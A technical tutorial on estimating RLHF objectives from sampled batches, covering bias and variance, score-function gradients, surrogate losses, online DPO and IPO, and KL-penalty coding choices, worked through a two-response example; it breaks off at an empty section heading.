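# Estimating RLHF objectives from batches of sampled prompts and responses: unbiasedness, variance and the cost of sampling

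## What does RLHF maximise, and what has to be sampled?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Before this stage, the model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus, and usually also to imitate example answers written by people. During RLHF it generates its own answers, a second model rates them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model to make highly rated answers more likely. The second model stands in for human judges, who would be far too slow. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from books in a cheerful or a vivid style. Each run used two million generated continuations, and 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train the model that rated them.

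RLHF tries to maximise an average over all the prompts users might send and all the answers the model might give. Nobody can compute that average, so training relies on estimates from small random samples. Judging those estimates requires knowing exactly what the average contains and which model the answers come from.

### Policy, reference and reward

The text a user sends is the prompt, x, and the text the model returns is the response, y. Both are sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Ziegler and colleagues trained). A language model takes the prompt and whatever it has generated so far, and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

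π_θ(y|x) = π_θ(y₁|x) × π_θ(y₂|x, y₁) × π_θ(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing actions. Here the action is the response, so the policy π_θ is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Its parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts, and the "current policy" is the policy with the parameters it has at this step of training. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed model, usually a copy of the one that training started from.

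The learned reward r̂(x, y) is a single number for how good y is as a response to x. To get it, developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a model to the choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(people prefer y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one response's reward is higby 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. The developers then look for the r̂ that makes people's choices most probable.

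This formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's zero point, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers choose it themselves. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses, while Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), shifted it so that human-written summaries averaged 0. The choice of zero point does not change which policy is best, because adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to every policy's average, but it does affect how noisy the estimated gradients are.

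The learned reward r̂ can still be wrong, partly because people disagree about which responses are better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the labellers who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Most of their comparisons also concerned responses from models that had not yet gone through RLHF, so the reward model was trained on rather little of the kind of text it would later have to rate. A sound estimate of the average learned reward can still carry all of these errors, because they are errors in the learned reward itself.

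### The objective

With those pieces in place, the standard RLHF objective is

J(θ) = E_{x∼D, y∼π_θ(·|x)} [ r̂(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

E stands for expected value, an average in which each outcome is weighted by its probability. The subscript means that a prompt x is drawn from the prompt distribution D, then a response y from the current policy. The brackets contain the reward minus a penalty. The logarithm, or log-ratio, is positive if the current policy gives the response more probability than the reference does, and negative if it gives less. Averaged over the policy's own responses to a prompt, the log-ratio equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference (Tang, Chen and He, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, 2026). This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero if they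 are identical and positive otherwise. The number β > 0 sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference. J is often called the population objective because it averages over the whole population of prompts and responses, not a sample.

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on this penalised reward, taking the penalty from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used the same reward to train models to summarise Reddit posts. The 2022 InstructGPT paper wrote the objective as one expectation over customers' prompts and the policy's responses, with an optional term that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well.

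The penalty is included mostly because r̂ is flawed. A reward model is reliable, if at all, on text that resembles what the labellers saw, and a policy that moves far from the reference produces text that doesn't. Ziegler and colleagues expected that a policy maximising a positive-sentiment reward without the penalty would produce incoherent continuations. The penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single response. Some work omits it, such as Han and Hu's *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), which defines J as the average reward alone, the formula above with β = 0.

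### Why neither average can be computed

J contains two averages, one inside the other. The outer one is over prompts, whose distribution D is unknown. Developers have a file of prompts that they hope is typical (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), but no formula for the probability of a given prompt.

The inner average runs over responses to a single prompt. The model can compute the probability π_θ(y|x) of any given response, but there are too many responses to sum over. In Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, the continuations were only 24 tokens long, but a vocabulary of 50,257 allows about 7 × 10¹¹² different continuations of that length. A whole training run used two million. The KL divergence is an average over the same responses, so it can't be computed exactly either, even though the log-ratio of any one response is easy to compute.

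So training draws a batch: B prompts, then G responses to each from the current policy, N = BG in all. The natural estimate of J replaces both expectations with plain averages,

Ĵ = (1/BG) × the sum, over all BG responses, of [ r̂(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), for example, Hou, Du and colleagues generated between 1 and 16 responses to each of 1,024 prompts, and updated the parameters once for every 128 prompts. With four responses per prompt, each update has B = 128, G = 4 and N = 512. Each round of generation supplies eight updates, so only the first uses responses sampled from exactly the current policy. The effect of using older responses is a separate question from how good an estimate Ĵ is when the responses come from the current policy.

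### Sampling a response and scoring one

A language model *samples* a response one token at a time. It computes the probabilities for the first token, draws one at random according to them, appends it to the prompt, and repeats the process for the next token. It stops when it draws a special token that ends the response or reaches a length limit. A response of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 such rounds, and in ordinary sampling no round can start until the previous one has produced its token.

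*Scoring* a response means computing the probability that a model gives to an existing text. Because the text is already known, the model can compute all 1,000 token probabilities in parallel, in a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network). The sum of their logarithms is log π_θ(y|x). Han and Hu note that scoring is typically much faster than sampling.

Sampling and scoring have to use the same distribution. Ziegler and colleagues wanted less random text than GPT-2 produces by default. This is normally done by lowering the "temperature", a setting that sharpens the next-token probabilities during sampling. They instead built the lower temperature into the model before training, so that they sampled and scored with the same probabilities.

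The objective needs sampling from only one model. Its expectation runs over responses from the current policy, and everything else in the formula takes such a response as given: the reward model reads it and returns a number, and the policy and the reference each score it in one pass. The reference generates nothing. In the overview of model roles that Shen, Luo and colleagues give in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the reference's only job is to supply the penalty, and training never updates it. (Their list also has a "critic", a model that predicts future reward from a half-finished response. Some algorithms use one to reduce noise, but it is no part of J.)

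J is an expectation over responses from the current policy, which changes at every update, so developers have to keep generating new responses. Sampling from the reference would take less compute, because the reference never changes and developers could generate its responses once, store them and reuse them for the whole run. Some methods do sample from the reference, but they need either a correction or a different objective.

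### An example with two responses

As an example small enough to work out by hand, suppose there is one prompt with two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives A probability p = σ(θ). Currently p = 0.2, so θ ≈ −1.39. The reference policy gives each response probability 0.5.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 1 | 0 |
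| Probability under the current policy | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability under the reference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Log-ratio, policy to reference | −0.916 | 0.470 |
| Score (derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ) | 0.8 | −0.2 |

With only two responses, we can compute the objective exactly. The average reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.2 × (−0.916) + 0.8 × 0.470 ≈ 0.193. With β = 0.1, J = 0.2 − 0.0193 ≈ 0.181. A's log-ratio is negative, so the KL penalty is a small bonus for that response; only the average log-ratio over both responses has to be positive.

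In this example, J is largest at θ = 1/β, so a smaller β makes the best policy favour A more strongly. For β = 1 the best policy chooses A with probability 0.73, and for β = 0.1 the penalty is so weak that it chooses A almost every time.

### Expected value, bias and variance

Now suppose we cannot compute these sums and must estimate the average reward from four sampled responses. The estimate is the share of A's among the four. It can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so it never equals the true value of 0.2. About 41% of the time (0.8⁴), none of the four is A and the estimate is 0.

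An estimator is a rule for computing a number from a random batch, and its expected value is the average of that number over all the batches that could have been drawn. The bias is the expected value minus the true value, and an estimator is unbiased if its bias is zero. The share of A's in a batch is unbiased because its expected value is 0.2, the true value. The variance is the average squared distance between the estimate and its expected value. It is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for one response and a quarter of that, 0.04, for the average of four independent responses. The typical size of the error is the square root of the variance, which for four responses is 0.2, as large as the quantity being estimated.

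Drawing more samples reduces variance but not bias. Averaging the rewards of responses drawn from the reference, with no correction, would give an expected value of 0.5, a bias of 0.3 that would remain even with a million responses. The penalty estimate would be worse because it would have the wrong sign. The log-ratio in the table averages −0.223 over the reference's responses, so the formula would reward the policy for moving away from the reference.

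An unbiased estimator isn't always better than a biased one, because an estimator's average squared error is its bias squared plus its variance. Suppose p is 0.2. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns 0.3 has a bias of 0.1 and no variance, so its average squared error is 0.01. The average over four responses is unbiased, but its average squared error is 0.04. However, the constant estimator would still return 0.3 after training had raised p to 0.9, and its squared error would then be 0.36.

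### The gradient

Training uses the gradient, ∇J(θ), to determine how to change θ, since the value of J alone is not enough. The gradient has one number per parameter, giving the rate at which J rises as that parameter increases. An update moves θ a small distance along an estimate of the gradient. Because this estimate comes from a random batch, it has an expected value, a bias and a variance for each parameter, just as an estimate of J does.

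The example has one parameter, and its gradient can be computed exactly. With β = 0, the gradient is the derivative of p, which is p(1 − p) = 0.16. With β = 0.1, it is about 0.182. Raising θ by 0.1 would increase the probability of A from 0.2 to about 0.216.

The last row of the table, the gradient of each response's log-probability, makes an estimate possible. Statisticians call this gradient the response's *score*, which has little to do with scoring a response in the sense above. For A it is 1 − p = 0.8, and for B it is −p = −0.2. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, the two scores cancel, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0. Shen and colleagues show that the same holds for any policy, because probabilities always add up to 1 and a change in θ that makes some responses more likely must make others less likely by the same total amount. The rewards 1 and 0 do not depend on θ, so θ affects the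 average reward only through the probabilities of the responses. The score of a response in the batch measures how its log-probability changes with θ.

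## Why is a batch average right on average, and is its gradient right too?

With two possible responses, the share of A's in a sample was an unbiased estimate of the average reward. The batch estimate Ĵ has the same property for real prompts and responses, under a few conditions on how training draws them. But differentiating Ĵ like any other machine learning loss does not give an estimate of ∇J, because θ also determines which responses are likely to appear in the batch.

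### Why Ĵ is unbiased

Write f_θ(x, y) for the quantity in J's brackets, the reward minus the penalty. Call the prompts in the batch x₁ to x_B, and let y_ij be the jth response to prompt x_i. Ĵ is then the average of the BG numbers f_θ(x_i, y_ij). The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values (this is linearity of expectation, and it holds even if the numbers depend on one another), so

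E[Ĵ] = (1/BG) × the sum, over all i and j, of E[f_θ(x_i, y_ij)].

Each term involves two random draws, a prompt and a response. By the law of iterated expectations, we can average over the response first, with the prompt held fixed, and over the prompt afterwards:

E[f_θ(x_i, y_ij)] = E_{x∼D}[ E_{y∼π_θ(·|x)}[ f_θ(x, y) ] ] = J(θ).

Each of the BG terms has expected value J(θ), so their average does too. This holds for any batch size, so even a single response to a single prompt gives an unbiased estimate, though a very noisy one.

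The second step depends on several conditions. Each prompt must be drawn from D. Han and Hu point out that an average over responses to a fixed prompt is unbiased only for that prompt's inner expectation. Given the prompt, each response must come from π_θ, whose parameters were set before the draw. And f_θ must be the same function for every response, whatever else is in the batch. Subtracting the batch's mean reward from each reward breaks this condition and makes the estimated average reward 0 for every batch and every policy. The averages must also exist, so Han and Hu assume that generation always ends, which developers ensure with a length limit.

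### Dependent responses and reused prompts

The responses don't have to be independent for the batch average to be unbiased. Suppose the computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1, makes the first response A if u is below 0.2, and makes the second response A if u is above 0.8. Each response is A 20% of the time, but the two are never both A. The share of A's is 0.5 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is still 0.2. Its variance is 0.06, compared with 0.08 for two independent responses. Copying the first response instead of drawing a second would also keep the expected value at 0.2, but the variance would be 0.16. Discarding responses based on their rewards, however, can bias the average, because the remaining responses no longer have distribution π_θ.

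Prompts can also depend on one another. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* that developers usually draw prompts without replacement, so no prompt appears twice in a batch. In a shuffled file, every position is equally likely to hold any of the prompts, so each x_i has the right distribution on its own, which is all the proof requires.

When training works through the shuffled file batch by batch, each batch after the first is drawn only from unused prompts, and the policy has already learned from the earlier batches. Given this history, the expected value of Ĵ is an average over the remaining prompts, not over the whole file. With 128 prompts per batch and a file of 31,000, the difference is usually tiny at first, but by the last batch of a pass the choice of prompts is no longer random. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms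 for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by assuming that inputs arrive independently from a distribution that doesn't change over time. Without these assumptions, Williams noted, the expected reward may depend on the time step and the system's history.

Gong and colleagues define D as the distribution that gives every prompt in the training set the same probability, so J is the average over that set and Ĵ is an unbiased estimate of it. If the training set is itself a random sample of users' prompts, J is an unbiased estimate of the average over all users' prompts, but only for a policy chosen without using the training set. A policy trained on the set has adapted to those prompts and will usually do somewhat better on them than on new ones.

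### Differentiating the batch average

Ĵ has expected value J(θ) at every θ, but the gradient that software computes from it can be wrong on average. Neural-network software uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the arithmetic from the parameters to the loss and holds the sampled responses fixed. The reward of a fixed text does not depend on θ, so the derivative of every sampled reward is 0 in every batch. In the two-response example, however, the true gradient of the average reward is p(1 − p) = 0.16.

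The missing 0.16 comes from responses that change when θ changes. A computer could draw a response in that example by picking a random number u between 0 and 1 and returning A if u is below p = 0.2, and B otherwise. Raising θ by 0.1 raises p to about 0.216. For almost every u, the response and its reward stay the same. But if u lies between 0.2 and 0.216, the response changes from B to A and the reward jumps from 0 to 1. These jumps account for the whole increase in average reward, about 0.016 for a change of 0.1 in θ. A derivative computed separately for each u misses them because it only measures smooth change.

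*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) calls this draw-by-draw method the pathwise derivative. The method works if the quantity being averaged changes continuously with θ for every value of the random number, as in many models with continuous outputs. It fails here because tokens are discrete.

### The full gradient

To get the right answer, differentiate the exact average first and turn the result into something one can sample afterwards. For a single prompt, the average is the sum over all responses of π_θ(y|x) f_θ(x, y). Both factors may depend on θ, and the product rule gives two sums:

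∇ Σ_y π_θ(y|x) f_θ(x, y) = Σ_y f_θ(x, y) ∇π_θ(y|x) + Σ_y π_θ(y|x) ∇f_θ(x, y).

The second sum is already an average over the policy's responses, so a batch can estimate it. The first is not, because the factor π_θ(y|x) is missing. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π_θ = ∇π_θ / π_θ, so ∇π_θ = π_θ ∇log π_θ. Substituting this restores the missing factor:

∇ E[f_θ(x, y)] = E[ f_θ(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) + ∇f_θ(x, y) ].

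In the formula, ∇log π_θ(y|x) is the score from the example. The first term, f_θ times the score, accounts for how θ affects which responses the policy gives. The second term accounts for how θ affects the value of a given response. Simply differentiating the batch average gives only the second term.

*DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) goes through this derivation line by line and notes that people often forget the second part, because in many problems f does not depend on θ. It also gives a small example in which both parts matter. A coin lands heads with probability θ, and pays 1 − θ for heads and 1 + θ for tails. The average payoff is 1 + θ − 2θ², with derivative 1 − 4θ. At θ = 0.3 the derivative is −0.2, so lowering θ slightly would raise the average payoff. Holding the coin's result fixed and differentiating only the payoffs gives 0.4 on average, which has the wrong sign.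 Adding the score part, −0.6, gives the correct derivative of −0.2.

In J, θ enters f_θ only through the penalty. Its direct part is −β times the score, which averages to zero. (Programs code the penalty in several ways, and some of them get its gradient wrong.) That leaves

∇J(θ) = E[ f_θ(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) ],

and the batch estimate is the average of f_θ(x_i, y_ij) ∇log π_θ(y_ij|x_i) over all BG responses. It is unbiased for the same two reasons as Ĵ, linearity and iterated expectations, with f_θ times the score in place of f_θ. By contrast, differentiating Ĵ with the samples held fixed gives −β times the average score, which is pure noise around zero.

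Here is the score-function estimate for the two-response example, with β = 0:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Reward × score | 0.8 | 0 |

The average of the last row is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.16, the true gradient. One response in five gives 0.8 and the rest give 0, so no single response gives 0.16. With β = 0.1, the same calculation with the penalised rewards gives 0.182, which is also the exact gradient.

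Williams studied this estimator in 1992, for networks of units that produce random outputs and then receive one number as a reward. After each trial, the algorithm changes every weight by a learning rate times the reward times the score for that weight. Williams called algorithms of this form REINFORCE and proved that, if all weights share the same learning rate, the average change is the learning rate times the gradient of the expected reward. With different positive learning rates, the average change no longer points along the gradient, but it is still in a direction in which the expected reward increases. One of the units Williams analysed outputs 1 with probability σ(s), where s is a weighted sum of its inputs. The score for each weight is the output minus σ(s), multiplied by that weight's input. With a single input fixed at 1, this unit is the two-response policy, and the formula gives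 the two scores in the table.

REINFORCE uses the reward's value but not its derivative, so the gradient estimate is unbiased whether the reward comes from a neural network, a person or a program that checks mathematical answers.

### Surrogate losses

Backpropagation needs a quantity to differentiate, and Ĵ is the wrong one. Programmers therefore give it a *surrogate*, a formula they choose only for its derivative. For J, the simplest is

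S(θ) = (1/BG) × the sum, over all i and j, of sg[ f_θ(x_i, y_ij) ] × log π_θ(y_ij|x_i).

The stop-gradient operator sg returns its input unchanged, but backpropagation treats the result as a constant. Differentiating S therefore leaves f_θ unchanged and turns the log-probability into the score, which gives the estimate above. Most optimisation software minimises, so in practice the code contains −S. Apart from the weights, −S is the ordinary loss for training a model to imitate a set of texts. Here the texts are the model's own responses, each weighted by its penalised reward.

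The value of S is useless for judging progress. In the example with β = 0, its expected value is p log p, which is −0.322 at p = 0.2, where the average reward is 0.2. As the policy improves from p = 0.2 to p = 0.37, S falls to −0.368, and it starts to rise only after that. A developer watching S would think training was going badly. The average reward is the number to plot, and recording it takes no extra work.

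Schulman and colleagues also give a surrogate whose value is Ĵ. It replaces the log-probability with the ratio π_θ(y|x) / sg[π_θ(y|x)]. The ratio equals 1, and its derivative is again the score. Either surrogate gives an unbiased gradient only at the parameters that generated the batch. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) likewise states that reusing responses from an earlier policy requires a correction to its own gradient estimate.

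The general theory behind surrogates covers more than a single random response. Schulman and colleagues represent a computation as a network of deterministic and random nodes, called a stochastic computation graph. In the gradient estimate, each random node that θ influences directly contributes the gradient of its log-probability, multiplied by the sum of the costs that come after it. Each cost that θ reaches without passing through a random node contributes its ordinary derivative.

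A language model's response is a chain of such random nodes, one per token. The reward comes after all of them, so the same reward multiplies every token's score. If training splits the penalty into one term per token, the sum that multiplies a later token's score can omit the terms for earlier tokens without changing the expected gradient, because the later token can't affect them. Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019) build on this framework in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* and note that the general estimator is unbiased but often has high variance.

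A surrogate with a stop-gradient gives the correct first derivative, but Foerster and colleagues show that using it to compute second derivatives gives the wrong result, because the frozen f_θ no longer depends on θ. In their coin example, the true second derivative is −4, but the surrogate method gives −2. Newton's method, which divides the first derivative by the second to choose its step, goes straight from θ = 0.3 to the best value, 0.25, if it uses −4. With −2, it alternates between 0.2 and 0.3 forever. They fix this by using the ratio form without the stop-gradient on f_θ, which has correct derivatives of every order, though standard RLHF training needs only the first.

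### Losses on a fixed dataset

The gradient has a score part only because θ affects which samples are drawn. When the data are fixed in advance, as in most of machine learning and in one of the main alternatives to RLHF, ordinary differentiation is enough.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. If the policy could be any distribution at all, the one that maximises J would give each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, the loss is

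ℓ_θ = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

The difference inside σ is the reward gap that the policy implies between the two responses. The full loss is the average of ℓ_θ over a dataset of comparisons that does not depend on θ. Its gradient is therefore the average of the gradients for individual comparisons, and backpropagating through the average loss on a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it.

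In the two-response example, the implied reward gap is βθ. Rewards of 1 and 0 mean people prefer A 73% of the time, so with enough comparisons the DPO loss is smallest where σ(βθ) = 0.73, which gives θ = 1/β. The same θ maximises J. The two methods agree here because preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the policy can represent the best distribution.

### Losses on resampled pairs

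Online DPO applies the same loss to new pairs. The current policy generates both responses, a person or a model picks the better one, and training takes a step on ℓ_θ before generating the next pairs. Now θ influences the data again, and the gradient of the average loss has two parts:

E[ ∇ℓ_θ ] + E[ ℓ_θ × (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) + ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)) ].

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for ranked lists of K responses, with K scores in the second part. Online methods normally compute only the first part. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Calandriello, Guo and colleagues make this choice explicit by placing a stop-gradient around the policy that generates the pairs.

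*SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) argues that omitting the second part of the gradient is a mistake, because ignoring the policy's influence on its own training pairs leads to worse alignment. Its method adds that part back, and the paper reports better results than existing iterative methods. However, the second part moves the policy away from the one that maximises J. Calandriello and colleagues prove that, if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, online DPO without the second part stays at the policy that maximises J once it gets there. *Trust Region Preference Approximation* (2025) observes that the complete gradient need not be zero at that policy.

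The two-response example shows why. With β = 1, J's best policy chooses A with probability 0.73. At that point the implied reward gap is correct, and the first part of the gradient is zero for any mix of pairs. The second part changes the mix. A pair with one A and one B has an average loss of 0.58, while a pair of identical responses always has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69, because there is nothing to tell apart. The complete gradient therefore pushes towards more mixed pairs, and the policy settles at p ≈ 0.69. The average loss is lower there, but the policy gives A, the better response, less often than J's optimum requires.

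Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, found a further difficulty with the SAIL objective. For a simplified class of policies, they could guarantee a single, well-behaved peak only close to the starting parameters. Adding another KL penalty extends the guarantee to a larger region, and they report that this also works better than plain SAIL in experiments. However, the extended guarantee applies to the modified objective and does not establish how close its peak is to J's.

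So dropping the second part is defensible, but what remains is not ∇J either. For a pair of responses drawn from the current policy, ∇J weights the difference between their scores by the error in the implied reward gap (the true gap minus the implied one), while online DPO weights it by the error in the implied preference probability. Both errors are zero at the same policy, but they differ elsewhere because σ flattens out for large gaps, so a big error in the gap can be a modest error in probability. With one parameter, this changes only the size of the step, but with many prompts and parameters it also changes the direction.

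Changing how training pairs are sampled can bring the two closer together. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyse one such sampler, PILAF, in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. It draws some pairs from the current policy and others from two altered versions of it, one pushed further from the reference and one pulled closer. The flatter σ is at a pair's implied gap, the more often this mixture draws the pair, which roughly cancels the distortion. In the example with p = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the true error in the gap is 1.14 and the corrected weight is 1.07. With β = 1, the error is 2.39 and the weight is 3.32, so the match is poor when the implied gap is far off. Shi and colleagues warn that training can diverge in such cases. They also show that online DPO with this sampler can end up worse than RLHF if the policy cannot represent the best distribution.

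Another online loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), optimises a different objective. It replaces DPO's logarithm with a square, which pushes the difference in log-ratios between the preferred and rejected response towards a fixed target, 1/(2β). Calandriello and colleagues prove that the expected gradient of online IPO, with sampling frozen, is the same up to scale as that of a game in which the policy plays against a copy of itself. The policy maximises the probability that people prefer its response to the copy's, minus the usual KL penalty. The copy must stay fixed during each update because a policy beats an identical copy exactly half the time, whatever θ is, so differentiating through both players would leave no preference signal.

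*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds for each sample, not only on average. Up to scaling and clipping, the gradient of online IPO on a single pair is a score-function estimate for that game. Ordinary differentiation of a squared loss therefore gives REINFORCE for another objective. That objective changes after every update because the opponent changes. The paper's proof that training converges requires a strong enough KL penalty.

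For the two-response example with β = 1, these are the policies at which each method comes to rest:

| Method | Effect of θ on sampling | Final probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF objective J, score-function gradient | Included | 0.73 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | None | 0.73 |
| Online DPO | Ignored | 0.73 |
| Online DPO with the complete gradient, as in SAIL | Included | 0.69 |
| Online IPO | Ignored | 0.56 |

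Online IPO ends at 0.56 because it maximises the chance of winning a comparison. A's reward is 1 higher than B's, but its chance of winning against any opponent is only 0.23 higher. A smaller β would bring the result closer to 0.73.

These methods have worked well in practice even though they ignore the effect of θ on sampling. On a summarisation task, Calandriello and colleagues found that online DPO and online IPO clearly outperformed the versions trained on fixed pairs. They caution that the task suited online methods, because the starting model could already write good summaries and so generated useful pairs from the start.

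## Which ways of coding the KL penalty give the right gradient?

As in the online DPO loss, θ affects the KL penalty both through the log-ratio of each response and through which responses the policy gives. Programmers can choose among several formulas for estimating the penalty and two places to put the estimate. Most combinations capture only one of θ's two effects, though a few of those still give the right gradient. One very common combination penalises a different divergence, and another pushes the policy away from the reference.

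### Three estimates of one divergence

For a response y to a prompt x, let w = π_ref(y|x) / π_θ(y|x). This ratio is above 1 if the reference gives the response more probability than the current policy does. In a 2020 blog post, John Schulman compared three ways to estimate the KL divergence from a single response drawn from the policy:

- K1 = −log w
- K2 = ½ (log w)²
- K3 = w − 1 − log w

K1 is the log-ratio in J, so it is unbiased. K3 adds w − 1 to K1. This term averages to zero if the policy can produce every response that the reference can, because w times the policy's probability is the reference's probability, and the reference's probabilities sum to 1. K3 is then unbiased too. K2 has a different average, so it is biased, though only slightly when the two models are close.

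In the two-response example, with p = 0.2 and a reference that gives each response probability 0.5, the estimates are:

| | Response A | Response B | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| K1 | −0.916 | 0.470 | 0.193 |
| K2 | 0.420 | 0.110 | 0.172 |
| K3 | 0.584 | 0.095 | 0.193 |

K3 became popular because it is never negative and is usually less noisy than K1. Here its variance is 0.04, compared with 0.31 for K1. But K3 can also be much noisier than K1. If the policy gave A a probability of only 0.001, w for A would be 500, and the variance would be about 240 for K3 and 0.05 for K1. About 90% of the time, a sample of 100 responses would contain no A, and the K3 estimate would be 0.19 when the true divergence is 0.69.

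Something similar happens with real models. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) measured how far a GPT-2 model had moved after training to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. Using one continuation per prompt, K1 gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while K3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. K3's problems came from rare continuations, often negative reviews, that the original model had considered much more likely than the trained model did. Amini and colleagues attribute K3's low average to numerical instability, but rare, enormous values of w would also produce a low average in most finite samples.

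### In the loss or in the reward

A program that puts the penalty *in the reward* treats the KL estimate as a constant and subtracts β times the estimate from the reward. The surrogate loss then multiplies the estimate by the score. A program that puts the penalty *in the loss* adds β times the estimate to the loss as a separate term and backpropagates through it.

By the two-part formula for the gradient of an average, the full gradient of the penalty is E[K × score] + E[∇K], where K is any of the unbiased estimates. The reward placement computes only the first part, and the loss placement only the second. To see what each one gives, note that the reference does not depend on θ, so ∇log w = −score and ∇w = −w × score. Hence

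- ∇K1 = score
- ∇K2 = −log w × score
- ∇K3 = (1 − w) × score

Putting K1 in the loss adds only noise to the gradient, as the penalty did when we differentiated Ĵ directly. Putting K1 in the reward multiplies the score by −log w. This gives the right gradient, because the part it leaves out is that noise, which averages to zero.

K2 in the loss also multiplies the score by −log w, so it gives the same gradient as K1 in the reward for every response. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that K2 gives an unbiased estimate of the KL gradient even though it is a biased estimate of the KL itself.

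With K3 in the loss, the expected gradient is the average of −w × score over the policy's responses, because the other term averages to zero. The factor w turns this into the average of −score over the reference's responses, which is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π_θ). This is the reversed divergence, which averages the log-ratio of reference to policy over responses from the reference. Both it and the intended divergence are zero when the two models agree, but the divergences differ elsewhere. A formula in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) makes the reversed divergence's gradient easy to check in the example, where it is the policy's probability of A minus the reference's, 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

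The values for the example, before multiplying by β, are:

| Coding | If the response is A | If the response is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient of the divergence | | | −0.222 |
| K1 in the loss | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| K2 in the loss | −0.733 | −0.094 | −0.222 |
| K3 in the loss | −1.2 | −0.075 | −0.300 |
| K1 in the reward | −0.733 | −0.094 | −0.222 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.467 | −0.019 | +0.078 |

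Training moves θ against the gradient of the penalty, so a negative gradient raises θ and brings p from 0.2 back towards the reference's 0.5. Putting K3 in the reward lowers θ instead. K3 is positive for both responses but larger for A, whose probability has fallen well below the reference's, so subtracting K3 lowers A's reward more and makes A even rarer. K1 avoids this because it is negative for A, so subtracting it raises A's reward.

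With β = 1 and K3 in the reward, a policy that starts with p below about 0.15 ends up always giving B, even though A has the higher reward. A policy that starts above that point ends up always giving A. Putting K3 in both the reward and the loss gives the right gradient, since 0.078 − 0.300 = −0.222.

Putting K3 in the loss pulls the policy towards the reference, but training converges to a different policy from the one that maximises J. With β = 1 it converges to p = 0.71 instead of 0.73, a negligible difference. With β = 0.1 it converges to p = 0.95, so the policy still gives the worse response 5% of the time, whereas the policy that maximises J gives it about once in 22,000 responses. The same β can therefore produce quite different policies in the two codings.

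### What a token-level loss leaves out

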